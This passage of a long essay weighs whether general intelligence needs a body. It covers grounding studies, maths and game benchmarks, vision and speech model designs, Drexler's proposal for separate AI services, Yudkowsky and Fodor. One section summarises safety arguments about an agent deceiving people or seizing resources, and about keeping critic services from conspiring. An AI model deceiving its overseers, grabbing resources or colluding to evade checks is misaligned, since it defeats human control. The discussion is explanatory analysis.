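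The table shows how often GPT-3, the largest model they tested, gave the right first answer when it had seen no example of that word.

| Words | Ordinary labels | Turned or swapped labels | Random labels | Guessing among words of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | About 0% |

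(The scoring was generous for colours. "Red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".)

Rotating the labels made almost no difference, so GPT-3 was using the relations between the words. It was still wrong at least 70% of the time. The smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, did no better than guessing at directions, so the ability appeared only in a much larger model. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do now.

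This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build the reasoner first and add the senses later. Text can teach a model how the directions relate to each other, and a few examples can then connect the whole set to a particular map. But the grids and colour codes were also text. The experiment shows that a model can transfer a structure from words to numbers, but not how well it could transfer that structure to the sight of a real street or sunset.

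### Touch, taste and movement

Colours and compass points have a simple structure. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered far more of the vocabulary, using ratings of about 4,442 words. In one set, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant or familiar each word was. In another, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what the word refers to through each of the senses and through actions of body parts such as the hand, mouth and foot. The team collected the same kinds of rating from language models. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university that led the work, these included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

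The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement. This is the expected order if models learn about bodies from what people write. Writers often mention whether something is frightening or delightful, but seldom that carrying a full tray takes the back and stomach as well as the hands.

Models trained on both text and images matched people better on features related to sight than models trained on text alone. The models trained on images were also newer, so other improvements may have contributed, but images are the most likely reason for a gain on visual features. Researchers could not make the same comparison in children by raising one on text alone and another on text and pictures. For this reason, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*,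 regard language models as a powerful tool for separating the contributions of language and the senses to human concepts.

Some of the missing knowledge may be easy to supply. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later finding that extra training on a sample of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's performance. But a model that gives good ratings on request may not use the same knowledge elsewhere. In one comparison that didn't rely on asking for ratings, no model's responses correlated with people's above 0.37, while people's responses correlated with each other above 0.9.

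This is good evidence that a body affects which concepts a learner acquires, but much weaker evidence for premise 3. The ratings describe how people experience things, so a model that rates "kick" differently from people lacks some knowledge of human bodies. People born blind similarly lack some knowledge of colours, yet they reason perfectly well. To support premise 3, a critic would have to show that the models also reason worse.

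### Research mathematics and games without instructions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so a fluent but mistaken argument gets no credit. When Epoch AI introduced the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set too easy to measure further progress.

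Mathematics is at the end of Kirsh's continuum where he expected the solver's body to matter least, so this result fits his view. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that abstract thought is built from bodily experience. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) relies on a well-known form of that idea from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, in which people use metaphor to construct abstract concepts from bodily experience. That may be true of people, but GPT-6 Astra has no bodily experience to start from. At most, it was trained on text in which people used these metaphors.

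ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, depends less on book knowledge. The player gets a small game on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions, and has to try actions, watch what changes, infer the rules and the goal, and then win without wasting too many moves. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and the Standard one treats every company's models alike. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the information a model keeps in view. The gap is another example of how much a better interface can improve results while the reasoner stays the same.

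ARC-AGI-3 is closer than mathematics to what the critics care about, because the player learns by acting. Held thought his passive kittens had missed this kind of practice. GPT-6 Astra gets it without muscles or balance, so if intelligence requires acting on one's surroundings, acting through a keyboard may be enough.

Astra and its competitors have no body, but they learn from images as well as text, so these results don't show how a model without sight would do. OpenAI also doesn't publish everything it trains its models on, and the data may include recordings of people or robots moving. The two tests cover only part of general intelligence. They include little of the everyday judgement that language models lacked in Butter-Bench, and none of the grasping they failed at in the simulated humanoid.

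Premise 3 is therefore false if it says that real reasoning is impossible without a body. A critic can still hold that models without a body will always lack some important part of general intelligence. But the abilities that such models seemed to lack have been changing quickly. Both scores were close to zero when the tests appeared, so a critic now needs to say which failures will last and why a lack of data can't explain them.

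### A body, or something outside the text

The best-known critic of language models is Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks that recognise images. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI, a company with a reported billion dollars of funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models useful but doesn't expect them to lead to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

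LeCun has supported this in talks with a rough calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry something like 2 million bytes per second. That makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But one moment's view is usually almost the same as the last, so counting bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn from them. A child born blind receives almost none of this stream and still learns to reason. Touch and hearing give her other evidence about the same world, so her case doesn't refute LeCun's wider claim that intelligence has to be learned from the senses. It does show that the calculation can't establish it.

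His alternative is a world model, which he says lets a system "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A machine with a good world model could predict that a cup will fall if pushed off a table, and decide not to push it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who founded another company in this field, says that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time.

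LeCun's argument is mostly about what a machine should learn from. Learning by watching requires a camera, and much of the training could use existing video. He also accepts modules. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* divides the proposed system into separate parts for perception, prediction, action and other functions, although most of them would learn together.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) come closer to premise 3 in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, their report on a workshop held in August 2025. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. They point out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, that many animals are intelligent without language, and that human abilities developed from those of other animals. One participant, the neuroscientist Joe Paton, asks how a language model could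 understand the word "grasp" "if it has never grasped anything". A partial answer is that people born without arms usually recognise other people's hand actions as efficiently as anyone else.

Like Brooks's argument from evolution, these examples are weak evidence about machines, which don't have to evolve. Fellous and colleagues also describe intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that helps an organism learn, survive and reproduce, so a body is almost required by definition. Elsewhere they suggest that a body may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to the actual kind, but they don't explain how to tell the two apart. If the simulated kind could do every task as well as the actual kind, their hypothesis would no longer predict that a machine without a body will fall short at anything.

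Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a middle position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience, and argue that a purely digital agent could have all four.

They think prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text very well by learning its statistics. Motivation does need grounding, because a system needs some outside standard to count one state as better than another. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what its actions change, but it can do that by running a program or playing a game. To learn from experience, it needs feedback on how well it did, and a chess game or a mathematical proof supplies that as reliably as a physical fall. Motivation, causal understanding and learning all require something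 outside the symbols that responds consistently to what the agent does.

Their example is a language model whose job is to earn money online. It sells small programs, keeps notes on which earn the most, and asks a human helper to handle payments and websites that block bots. The model must come up with all the ideas itself. The example makes their position vivid but doesn't test it, because they assume that a good enough model would succeed. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because there a model does work out causes by acting in a digital environment.

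They make two large concessions. First, they expect intelligent machines to arise first in embodied form, because it's hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world. GPT-6 Astra's results make this expectation look doubtful, at least for abstract reasoning. Second, they grant that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects move and balance, but they argue that an agent in an entirely digital environment can be intelligent without that intuition. That is true on their definition, but many people would hesitate to call a machine generally intelligent if it couldn't predict which way a stack of plates would fall.

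The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts in an environment and remains the same individual over time. Ma and Narayanan use the word only for presence in physical space. A model that controls a character in a realistic simulation would therefore be embodied by the first definition but not the second. Both papers hold that an intelligent agent must act in surroundings that respond to it, and that reading is not enough. In practice, they disagree about whether those surroundings must obey something like the laws of physics.

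The computer scientist Christopher Kanan, who also took part in the workshop, would stop using a single term for general intelligence. He expects systems without human-like minds to do much useful intellectual work, and thinks that only human-like AI requires some form of embodiment. This seems sensible, because builders have little reason to give a body to a machine meant to prove theorems and write software, though they may have more reason to give one to a companion meant to understand what it's like to be tired.

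### Borrowing from people who have bodies

The critic can still reply that these models depend on bodies indirectly, because they learned from the writing of billions of people who saw, touched and moved things. On this account, bodily experience was still necessary, and the models drew on it through text.

Much of this reply is true. The colour experiments detect traces of human eyesight in text, and no one has trained a broadly capable reasoner without human writing. But the reply changes the claim from saying that a general intelligence needs its own body to saying that it must learn from people who had bodies, or from their books. Immanuel Kant lectured on geography for decades without travelling far from Königsberg. He relied on travellers for his facts, but nobody concludes that he had to visit a desert before he could reason about one.

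In the terms used for children, this is at most a developmental dependence, and the development took place in the people who wrote the text. It doesn't stop an engineer, because the writing already exists. An engineer who builds a reasoner from text and later connects it to cameras and arms is still building it separately from perception and movement.

Borrowing also can't explain everything the models do. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. The 2017 Go system started from the rules and used no human games. Such programs are narrow, but they learned to plan many moves ahead without borrowing from anyone's physical experience. Developers now train language models in a similar way, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so part of the models' skill at these problems comes from practice.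 But the models first learned to read from human text, and it's unclear how far practice alone would have taken them.

Experimenters could measure how much the bodily experience recorded in text contributes to a model's abilities by training two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. They would remove as many descriptions of sights, sounds, textures and movements as possible from one model's text, and an equal amount of other material from the other's. If bodily experience is what makes reasoning possible, the model trained without these descriptions should do worse at mathematics and logic as well as at describing physical settings such as kitchens. If it does worse only at describing physical settings, then the bodily experience in text supplies knowledge of the physical world and little else. The removal would never be complete, because bodily language is everywhere, including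 in abstract phrases such as "grasping an argument".

The reply is strongest for knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass or how a shirt sleeve feels as it begins to slip. Most people couldn't describe these things if they tried. A machine can't learn from text what the text doesn't contain, which may partly explain why the models' word ratings differ most from people's on movement and why so many of the robots they direct fail at grasping. A machine has to get this knowledge from recordings of people moving or from practice with its own hand.

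## Adding sight and hearing to a language model

Engineers can connect a camera to a language model already trained on text, or train one network on pictures and text from the start. Researchers can build both kinds of model with the same data and the same amount of computing, so they can compare separate and integrated construction more fairly than they can with driverless cars or household robots. They can make a similar comparison with speech.

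### Two tangled cables

Suppose someone photographs two white cables tangled behind a desk, one running to a lamp and the other to a printer. She gives a model the photograph and asks which plug belongs to the lamp.

In late fusion, separate components process the picture and the words before a later part of the system combines them. The picture goes to an image encoder, often a network already trained to match photographs with captions. The encoder divides the picture into small squares, for example 256 squares of 14 × 14 pixels for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. After many layers of processing, it outputs a list of numbers for each square. A small network called a connector translates these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the translated lists and the words together.

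A typical caption, such as "cables behind a desk", leaves out which cable leads where, so training on captions may never teach the encoder to record that. The encoder also finishes processing the image before the language model has processed the question, so it can't focus on the lamp's cable.

Early fusion uses almost no encoder. Each square is represented by 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue at every pixel. One multiplication by a grid of weights converts them into the right format, and a single network processes squares and words together from its first layer. If the question comes before the picture, it can influence how the network processes the cables. The network is trained end to end, as a driverless car's can be, so it can also learn to follow a cable if enough of its training depends on doing so.

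Neither design can detect a cable too thin to show up at this resolution. Doubling the resolution in both directions produces 1,024 squares, and in early fusion the whole network has to process all of them.

### What 457 models showed

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare the designs. The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion weights, and most of their training data was captioned pictures or documents that mixed pictures and text. The team trained both designs from scratch on all the data, including the encoder. The main comparison therefore tests where in the model pictures and words should be combined, not whether the parts can be trained separately.

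The team estimated the computing used in training as

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, counting squares of a picture as tokens. An early-fusion model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, needs about 2.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. For late fusion, the team added the encoder's share, which is six times its number of weights times the number of image tokens.

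They then measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted text in documents outside its training data. In both designs, the loss of the best models was roughly proportional to C^(−0.049), where C is the amount of computing used, so ten times as much computing reduced the loss by about 11%. Early fusion had slightly lower loss among small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. Early-fusion models also needed fewer weights for the same result, used less memory and trained faster.

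The difference was also small on questions about pictures. After further training, an early-fusion model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions, compared with 46.8% for a late-fusion model of the same size. Early fusion had its largest lead on questions that require reading text in a picture (28.1% against 25.8%), while late fusion was ahead by less than half a point on two of the other sets.

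Late fusion, which uses a separate image encoder, did not do clearly worse when the encoder was trained along with the rest of the model. Keeping sight apart from language therefore did little harm at this scale. Shukor and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for extremely large models.

A second experiment comes closer to building the parts separately. The team started some models from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and trained others from scratch. The models trained from scratch caught up at predicting captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of pictures and text, but they needed up to a trillion to catch up on mixed documents and plain text. So starting from a finished language model saves a lot of training and apparently doesn't limit how good the final model can become. That helps an engineer who already has a language model,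 but one who would first have to train it might do better to train on everything at once.

Shukor and colleagues also trained a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, here eight, and a learned router sends each token to one of them. Many of these experts came to specialise in pictures or in text, mostly in the first and last layers, while those in the middle layers more often handled both. This learned division did better than one in which the team assigned one expert to pictures and one to text by hand. A network trained as a whole can therefore benefit from having parts, but people may not be good at deciding in advance how to divide it. The driverless car's fixed list of objects had the same weakness.

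### Whether seeing helps with reading

If perception contributes to reasoning in general, a model trained on pictures should reason better about text too. But training on pictures might make the model lose some of its knowledge of language, as training on movement did in some robots.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports an experiment with models of six sizes, up to 3 billion weights. Every model received the same 250 billion tokens of text, plus between 0 and 75 billion tokens of pictures with text. Adding pictures hardly changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks, but the models trained on them did much better at finding their way through mazes and maps described entirely in words.

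Those models had more training in total, which might explain an improvement, but not why it appeared in spatial tasks rather than in the overall average. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports the same pattern from experiments that varied the visual content of the training data. Adding visual content improved spatial reasoning in text and left general language scores about the same. Larger models trained on more data also got better at spatial reasoning without it, so pictures help with this skill but aren't the only way to learn it.

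An experiment that interferes with a trained network can show whether it actually uses what it learned from pictures. A network's state at any moment is a list of numbers, h, and a direction v is a particular pattern across that list. One standard way to remove the direction, if v has length 1, is to replace h with

h − (h·v)v.

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which has no component along v. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with visual training made models worse at spatial tasks in text but not at logical ones.

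This is the kind of intervention that premise 2 requires, and few of the brain studies could include one. The results support the premise for spatial reasoning but count against it for logic, at least in these models. In some of them, visual training only strengthened a pattern that was already there, so training on text must have produced part of it.

None of these experiments found that pictures do much harm to language. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise finds that visual data barely affects a model's performance on text, while text helps it with pictures. Its largest experiment combined 520 billion tokens of text with 520 billion from video, captioned images and recorded actions. After further training on visual questions, these models beat models that had started with text alone. Adding sight late may therefore make a model worse at seeing, even if its reasoning about text doesn't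 suffer.

Developers usually extract the words from scientific papers before training on them, which can scramble equations, tables and diagrams. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) describes training on images of the pages instead, and finds that the benefit comes mainly from content that text extraction can't reproduce faithfully. This use of sight has little to do with having a body, because the model is using it to read what people wrote.

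### A test that children can take

Models that answer university-level questions about pictures can still fail to follow a line. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of basic visual skill with 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a path through a maze, finding two identical shapes or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. When counting blocks, some of them hidden behind others, the adults were always right, and no model was right more than about a fifth of the time.

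In one question, which resembled the tangled cables, curving lines led from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched lines where they crossed, so it matched the cup and the apple core with each other's bins.

The team also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. On 20 questions, 20 points is only four answers, and all the children came from one school, so the age comparisons are only rough. The gap between models and adults was measured on the full test, so it is much more reliable.

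The gap has since narrowed a great deal. In the table, "with code" means that the model could write and run programs while working on the picture, for example to enlarge part of it. The figures in that column come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9% |
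| Kimi K3 | | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | |

The two Qwen models are the same size, and Qwen built the newer one on an architecture from an earlier generation. Better training therefore probably accounts for much of the rise from 28.9% to 65.7%. It is less clear what the model learned from that training. BabyVision has been public since January, so developers could have trained their models on similar puzzles, and staff from both companies helped make the test. On Kimi's private test of basic perception, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all scored between 57% and 60%. Kimi gives no human score for comparison, but a model that had mastered the basics of sight would presumably score higher.

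### Encoder, interface or reasoning

When a model picks the wrong plug, the encoder may have failed to record how the cables run, the connector may have lost that information, or the language model may have received it and reasoned badly. Chen and colleagues blame a bottleneck between seeing and reasoning. They think models turn shapes into something like a verbal description, such as "goes left, then down" for a curve, and lose the details that people use when they follow a line with their eyes.

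Their evidence is mostly the reasoning that models wrote out before giving wrong answers, which may not reflect how they reached those answers. Two of their other results fit the explanation poorly. Versions of Qwen's earlier models that reasoned in words before answering did slightly better than versions that didn't (22.2% against 19.5% for the largest). The team also asked image generators to draw the answers, which should avoid the bottleneck if words are the problem. The best got 18.3% of a similar set of questions right, and none solved any mazes. But these were different models and may have been worse at reasoning.

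A cleaner experiment would use a thousand photographs of tangled cables. The experimenter trains a small classifier, called a probe, to name the correct plug from the encoder's output, and trains another on the connector's output. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the first probe is right 95% of the time and the second 55%, the problem is probably in the connector. If both probes score 95% but the full model scores 60%, the information reached the language model but wasn't used properly. If the first probe does no better than guessing, the encoder probably lost the answer, though it might have stored it in a form too complicated for a small probe to read.

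The experimenter can test the reasoning alone by replacing the picture with an exact list of points along each cable. If the model still picks the wrong plug, it has a problem that better vision won't fix.

The scores with and without code are an indirect version of this test. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 points higher when it could run programs, with no change to its weights. Code lets a model enlarge a crossing and look again, or trace a line pixel by pixel without relying on its encoder. The picture file therefore contained answers that the model missed when it looked only once, and the model could reason well enough to find them with code. This comparison can't separate the encoder's errors from the connector's, but it shows how much a plain pipeline loses when the planner can't re-examine the image.

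### Speaking to a chain of three models

A voice assistant can be a chain of three modules. The first transcribes what a person says, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads it aloud. A direct speech model instead takes in sound and produces sound within one system.

The chain passes speech along as a transcript, which usually records only the words. "You fed the cat" can be a question, a compliment or an accusation, depending on how someone says it. A good transcriber may add a question mark, but it has no standard way to record that the speaker is close to tears. When OpenAI introduced its direct model GPT-4o in May 2024, it acknowledged that the language model in its earlier chain couldn't observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers, and that the chain couldn't produce laughter or singing.

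Timing is also worse in a chain. OpenAI reported an average delay of 5.4 seconds for its earlier chain with GPT-4, and 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in conversation. Engineers can make a chain much faster by starting each stage before the previous one has finished, but a transcript alone still doesn't show whether someone who pauses has finished speaking or is looking for a word.

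The early direct models had these advantages but reasoned worse. In December 2024 Artificial Analysis published Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly in writing, but its direct speech version got only 66%. A chain of transcription, GPT-4o and a synthetic voice came close to the written score. Even if transcription had ruined one question in ten, a chain would have got about 0.9 × 92% ≈ 83%. The direct model had access to more information than the chain, but its weaker reasoning lowered its score more than lost information lowered the chain's.

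By August 2025, OpenAI's next direct model had reached 83% on the same test. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much training can improve smaller models. The table gives average scores on a set of reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Written questions, before the new training | Written questions, after | Spoken questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.2% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
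| Phi-4-MM | 78.4% | 83.8% | 79.8% |

After training on speech, both models answered spoken questions slightly better than they had previously answered written ones. They still did better on written questions, by about two points for one model and four for the other. The training didn't damage their reasoning about text and seems to have improved it.

An experimenter has to put the same language model in both systems to find out what the direct design contributes. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) did this and found that one direct model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching chain, as if it were transcribing the speech internally. Another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently from its chain. The chains did better than the direct models in background noise.

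*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite about noise. With roughly matched language models, the direct system answered spoken Korean questions more accurately under every condition. Its lead was largest, at 11 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, when the noise was ten times as powerful as the voice. That experiment included only one direct model, and the two studies used different models and questions, so it is not yet clear which design generally handles noise better.

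The two designs also make different mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which the transcriber got an important word wrong and the language model repeated the error in its answer, while a direct model worked out from the sound what the speaker wanted. Anyone checking the chain's transcript could have seen which part caused the error. In another example, the direct model understood the request but wrote "rock" where the speaker had said "rap". The chain got the word right because its transcript was correct.

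Direct models don't yet make full use of their main advantage. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports that they retain information about how someone speaks but fail to use it in their answers. In the case of the cables, two successful probes and a wrong answer would reveal the same pattern. The paper attributes this failure to what developers train the models to do rather than to their architecture. If that is right, removing the interface makes tone available to the model, but developers must also train it on conversations in which the right reply depends on tone.

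## Drexler's proposal to build general intelligence from separate services

A voice assistant can be a chain of three models because a spoken exchange has obvious stages. A general intelligence built this way would need thousands of parts and some way of deciding which of them should handle each request. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, described how this might work in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each do one kind of task, such as translating, driving or proving theorems. Researchers who worried about advanced AI had usually imagined a single agent with goals of its own.

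Some of these services coordinate others, and some build new ones. If someone wants a translation from a language that no service covers, a development service can gather texts, train a network, test it and add it to the collection. No single service has to be general, because the collection can keep extending itself. Drexler believed such a collection would be a general intelligence in the full sense.

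Drexler also suggested how to send each task to the right service. A trained network represents every task and every service as a list of numbers, with similar ones close together, and the system picks the service nearest to the task. If no service is near enough, a development service develops a new one, which takes longer. The number of services was not an obstacle even then, since existing software could find the 100 nearest items among ten million in milliseconds.

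Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compares the idea to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built cars, cranes and guns separately, and each does its job better than a body does.

Drexler did not object to end-to-end training for a single service, but he doubted that anyone could use it for everything at once, because it was unclear what the inputs, outputs and training objective would be for a system that drives, converses and does research. He also thought a part trained for many uses would often be better than one trained inside a single application. Driving data may contain few examples of a child chasing a ball, which are common in playgrounds, so a car would do better to use a separate model of how people behave. But a single network trained on both roads and playgrounds would learn from those examples too, so this example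 supports broad training data, with or without separate parts.

### Why he thought services would be safer

Many researchers feared that a very capable agent would pursue its goals by deceiving people or seizing resources. A translation service, however capable, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Drexler argued that nearly all useful work divides into tasks like this, with limited scope and duration, so companies and governments have little practical reason to build a general agent.

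Engineers can also test a separate part alone, reuse it once it has proved reliable, and limit the information it receives and how much it remembers. They can have several services propose solutions and others look for faults. If five critics each miss 40% of the serious flaws in a plan, and they err independently, all five will miss a given flaw about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Drexler thought it would be easy to keep such critics from conspiring by giving them different training, different information and no memory of earlier cases.

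The 1% figure depends on that difference in training, because five copies of one model might all miss the same 40%. Many of today's services run on a few language models, so their errors probably overlap a good deal, much as a camera and a radar fail together in wet snow.

Drexler thought that services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and he expected that someone would build one unless others prevented it. Services that act on one another's results might also start to behave like an agent, even if nobody designed them to. He hoped that by the time such systems appeared, people would have very capable services to help contain them.

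### Yudkowsky's five levels

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, also thought intelligence consists of many specialised parts, but he compared them to organs. People need a heart to hunt, but hunting is not the heart's specific function, and losing it would end far more than their ability to hunt. By contrast, removing the translation service from Drexler's collection would remove only the ability to translate.

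Yudkowsky arranged the parts in five levels, each built on the one below. His main example was imagining a triangular light bulb.

| Level | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data, or neurons in a person | |
| Sensory modalities | Systems such as sight, which can form images as well as receive them | The picture of the bulb |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
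| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | "Triangular light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts directed at a goal | Working out how to make one |

When Yudkowsky tried this, he pictured a glass pyramid with edges that looked sharp enough to cut someone, and then the edges became rounded, all seemingly in less than a second. On his theory, concepts act on the visual system to form a picture, and the visual system detects problems that the concepts alone didn't reveal. He offered the example as an illustration of the theory and admitted that introspection is poor evidence. If he is right, a reasoning service that sent occasional requests to a separate vision service would be a poor substitute, because reasoning and vision have to exchange information throughout the thought.

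He argued that leaving out the lower levels forces a designer to write down endless facts by hand. Engineers who didn't know how a computer adds two 32-bit numbers might decide to store every answer. They would need 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion, while a circuit that works on the individual digits needs none. Similarly, a program without any kind of sight needs a rule saying that someone who went from A to B and then from B to C has gone from A to C, while a creature that can picture the route can see this without the rule.

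But Yudkowsky didn't think an AI needed human eyes. He suggested starting it in a simulated environment with senses designed for that environment. He also noticed a weakness in one argument for including senses, which is that early AI programs had none and failed. Those programs had no legs either, so he thought their failure didn't show that they needed senses.

Language models have since learned to use concepts from text alone, so building concepts up from sight isn't the only way. If text counts as a sensory modality, the requirement excludes very little. Later results fit his example of the route better. Training on pictures has improved models' reasoning about mazes and maps described in words, though it has done little for their general language scores.

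### The letter from the water company

A stronger argument against separate services comes from Jerry Fodor. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains, he counted the senses and language as modules, but not the central systems that form beliefs and make decisions. He excluded the central systems because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to a new belief, and because people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe.

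Suppose a small bakery uses separate services for baking, post and deliveries. On Tuesday its sourdough stops rising. The baking service identifies two possible explanations, a weak batch of flour and something in the water, and rates the flour as nine times as likely, based on past cases.

The post service has meanwhile filed a letter, marked "no payment due", in which the water company announces that it is temporarily adding more chlorine. Heavily chlorinated water can slow the microbes that make sourdough rise. This illustrates Fodor's first point, because nobody designing a post service would have thought to forward such letters to the baking service.

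His second concerns how strong a piece of evidence is. Without the letter, the odds are 9 to 1 that the flour is to blame rather than the water. Suppose a neighbour then writes that the café next door has had the same trouble with its bread. The chance of trouble at the café might be 60% if the water is the cause, but only 3% if the cause is the bakery's flour and the café buys from a different mill. The message is therefore 20 times as likely if the water is to blame. The odds become 20 to 9 for the water, which makes it about 69% likely to be the cause.

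But suppose the delivery service's records show that both businesses buy from the same mill. Bad flour would then affect the café as well, perhaps also with a 60% chance. The message would no longer favour either explanation, and the probability that the water is to blame would stay at 10%. So the post service can't work out on its own how important the message is, because that depends on a record the delivery service holds.

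The services could share their records, which would make the letter available, but something would still have to find it. The message about the café matters only in combination with the delivery record, and no service can check every combination, because 1,000 records form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

Drexler's method of matching by similarity can narrow the search, but its results depend on what the matching network has learned. In a simple version, each item is described by three numbers, for how far it concerns baking, plumbing and money, and each list is scaled to length 1. The similarity of two items is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The question about the bread is (1, 0, 0) and an invoice for flour is (0.8, 0, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.8. The water company's letter is (0, 0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the question is zero. A network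 that had learned what chlorine does to yeast might give the letter (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, which would raise the similarity to 0.6. But this network would already have done the hardest part of the baking service's reasoning. To do the same for every question, it would need the general knowledge that the proposal was supposed to divide among the services.

Drexler's better reply is that a service with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. His example is a translation system, which does nothing but translate, though almost any fact may help it with some sentence. The baking service could likewise be a network with broad knowledge that reads all the bakery's records but answers only questions about bread.

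This answers Fodor, but only because such a service isn't a module in his sense. The philosopher Collins explains that Fodor's modules are fast because each uses only its own store of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, evolutionary psychologists who think that reasoning is modular too have to use a looser definition. The reply also removes one of Drexler's safety measures, which was to let engineers limit what a service knows. Withholding the post from the baking service would make the service easier to control, but it would then probably identify the flour as the cause.

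People may also fall short of Fodor's standard. The psychologist John Morton (1985), in *Too little and too latent*, replied that he did not find in his own beliefs the unity that Fodor found in his. A baker might read the letter and still blame the flour the next day. A collection of services could therefore miss many connections and still reason as well as a person.

Fodor supported his case with the example of science, where a discovery in one field may bear on a theory in any other. But science is the work of specialists who exchange short papers, which looks rather like Drexler's proposal. Drexler used business as a similar example. A large company can do things that no individual could, because its chemists, accountants and engineers each learn different things, most of which have little bearing on the others' work. In both examples, though, every specialist already has a general mind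 and can notice when a letter about the water matters. The examples therefore show that general intelligences can divide up a job, but not that a general mind can arise from parts that lack one.

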